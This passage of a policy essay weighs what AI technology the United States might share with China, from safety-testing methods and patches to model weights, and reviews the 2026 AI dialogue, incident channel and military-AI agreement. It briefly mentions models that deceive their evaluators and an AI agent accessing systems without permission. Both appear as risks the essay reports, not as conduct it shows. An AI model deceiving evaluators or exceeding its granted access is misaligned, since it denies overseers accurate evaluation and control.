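| Weights | No | Largest, because the rival can remove the safeguards and work unseen |

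Sharing the first two is as irreversible as sharing weights, but the supplier has much less to regret if the rival stops cooperating. They also suit the small steps Lockwood and Thomas describe. One state could publish a method for testing whether a model deceives its evaluators, wait for the rival to publish something comparable, and then publish another.

When a company publishes a patch, users in rival countries already benefit. A supplier could go further and look for flaws in software that Chinese firms make and people abroad use. But China requires firms to report flaws to the state within two days, so if the supplier warned a firm about an unrepaired flaw, the state could learn of it before any customer did. Sending a tested patch with the warning would shorten the time customers are exposed, though they would still need time to install it.

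Limited hosted access raises the same problem on a larger scale, and a user could submit code that belongs to somebody else. Such access is easiest to justify for a product that is common in allied countries, because the supplier's own side also benefits. An American team could run the scan itself and deliver only the patches, which would also prevent distillation. But a rival that depended on such a service would know that Washington could end it overnight, so the rival would probably not slow its own programme in return.

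Giving a rival full hosted access or model weights is hard to justify on present evidence. The rival's intelligence service would benefit immediately, and no known form of monitoring could confirm that the rival had kept its commitments. The strongest exception would be a rival that already had an equivalent model, because it would gain little from the weights. For the same reason, the United States gave Britain its bomb designs only after Britain had built a bomb. But such a rival would also have little reason to offer much in return.

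Starting with the safest items also keeps later choices open, though a rival may respond in a friendly way only because it wants the next stage.

### What Washington and Beijing are discussing

The United States and China set up a dialogue on AI at the September 2026 summit in Washington. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements from both governments, which describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American statement calls the subject "super intelligence", the term President Trump prefers, and the Chinese statement calls it AI. Neither mentions giving the other country access to models.

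According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. The testing practices are safety methods, the second item in the table above and the only one that the announced agenda clearly includes.

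The incident channel is closer to a warning system than to shared technology. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says a likely trigger would be an AI agent accessing websites or other systems in either country without permission. Each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other. Experts interviewed by VOA did not expect the talks to cover technological cooperation, and Trump has made clear he does not want to share the American lead.

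Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major military operation should start without a human involved. The Chinese account is less specific. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. Patell and Guest would expect a rival to discount this kind of promise, because breaking it would have few consequences and be hard to detect.

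Three days before the meeting, however, the US Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese firms rent computing power. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that chips and export controls remained in dispute, and that the two leaders were expected to meet again in Miami in December.

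The United States still lets China buy Nvidia's second-tier H200 chip under licence. Bessent said Chinese firms had ordered few because they were trying to build their own chips. If he is right, a rival may turn down a limited offer that would leave it dependent on the supplier, so offering a restricted model would give the supplier little bargaining power.
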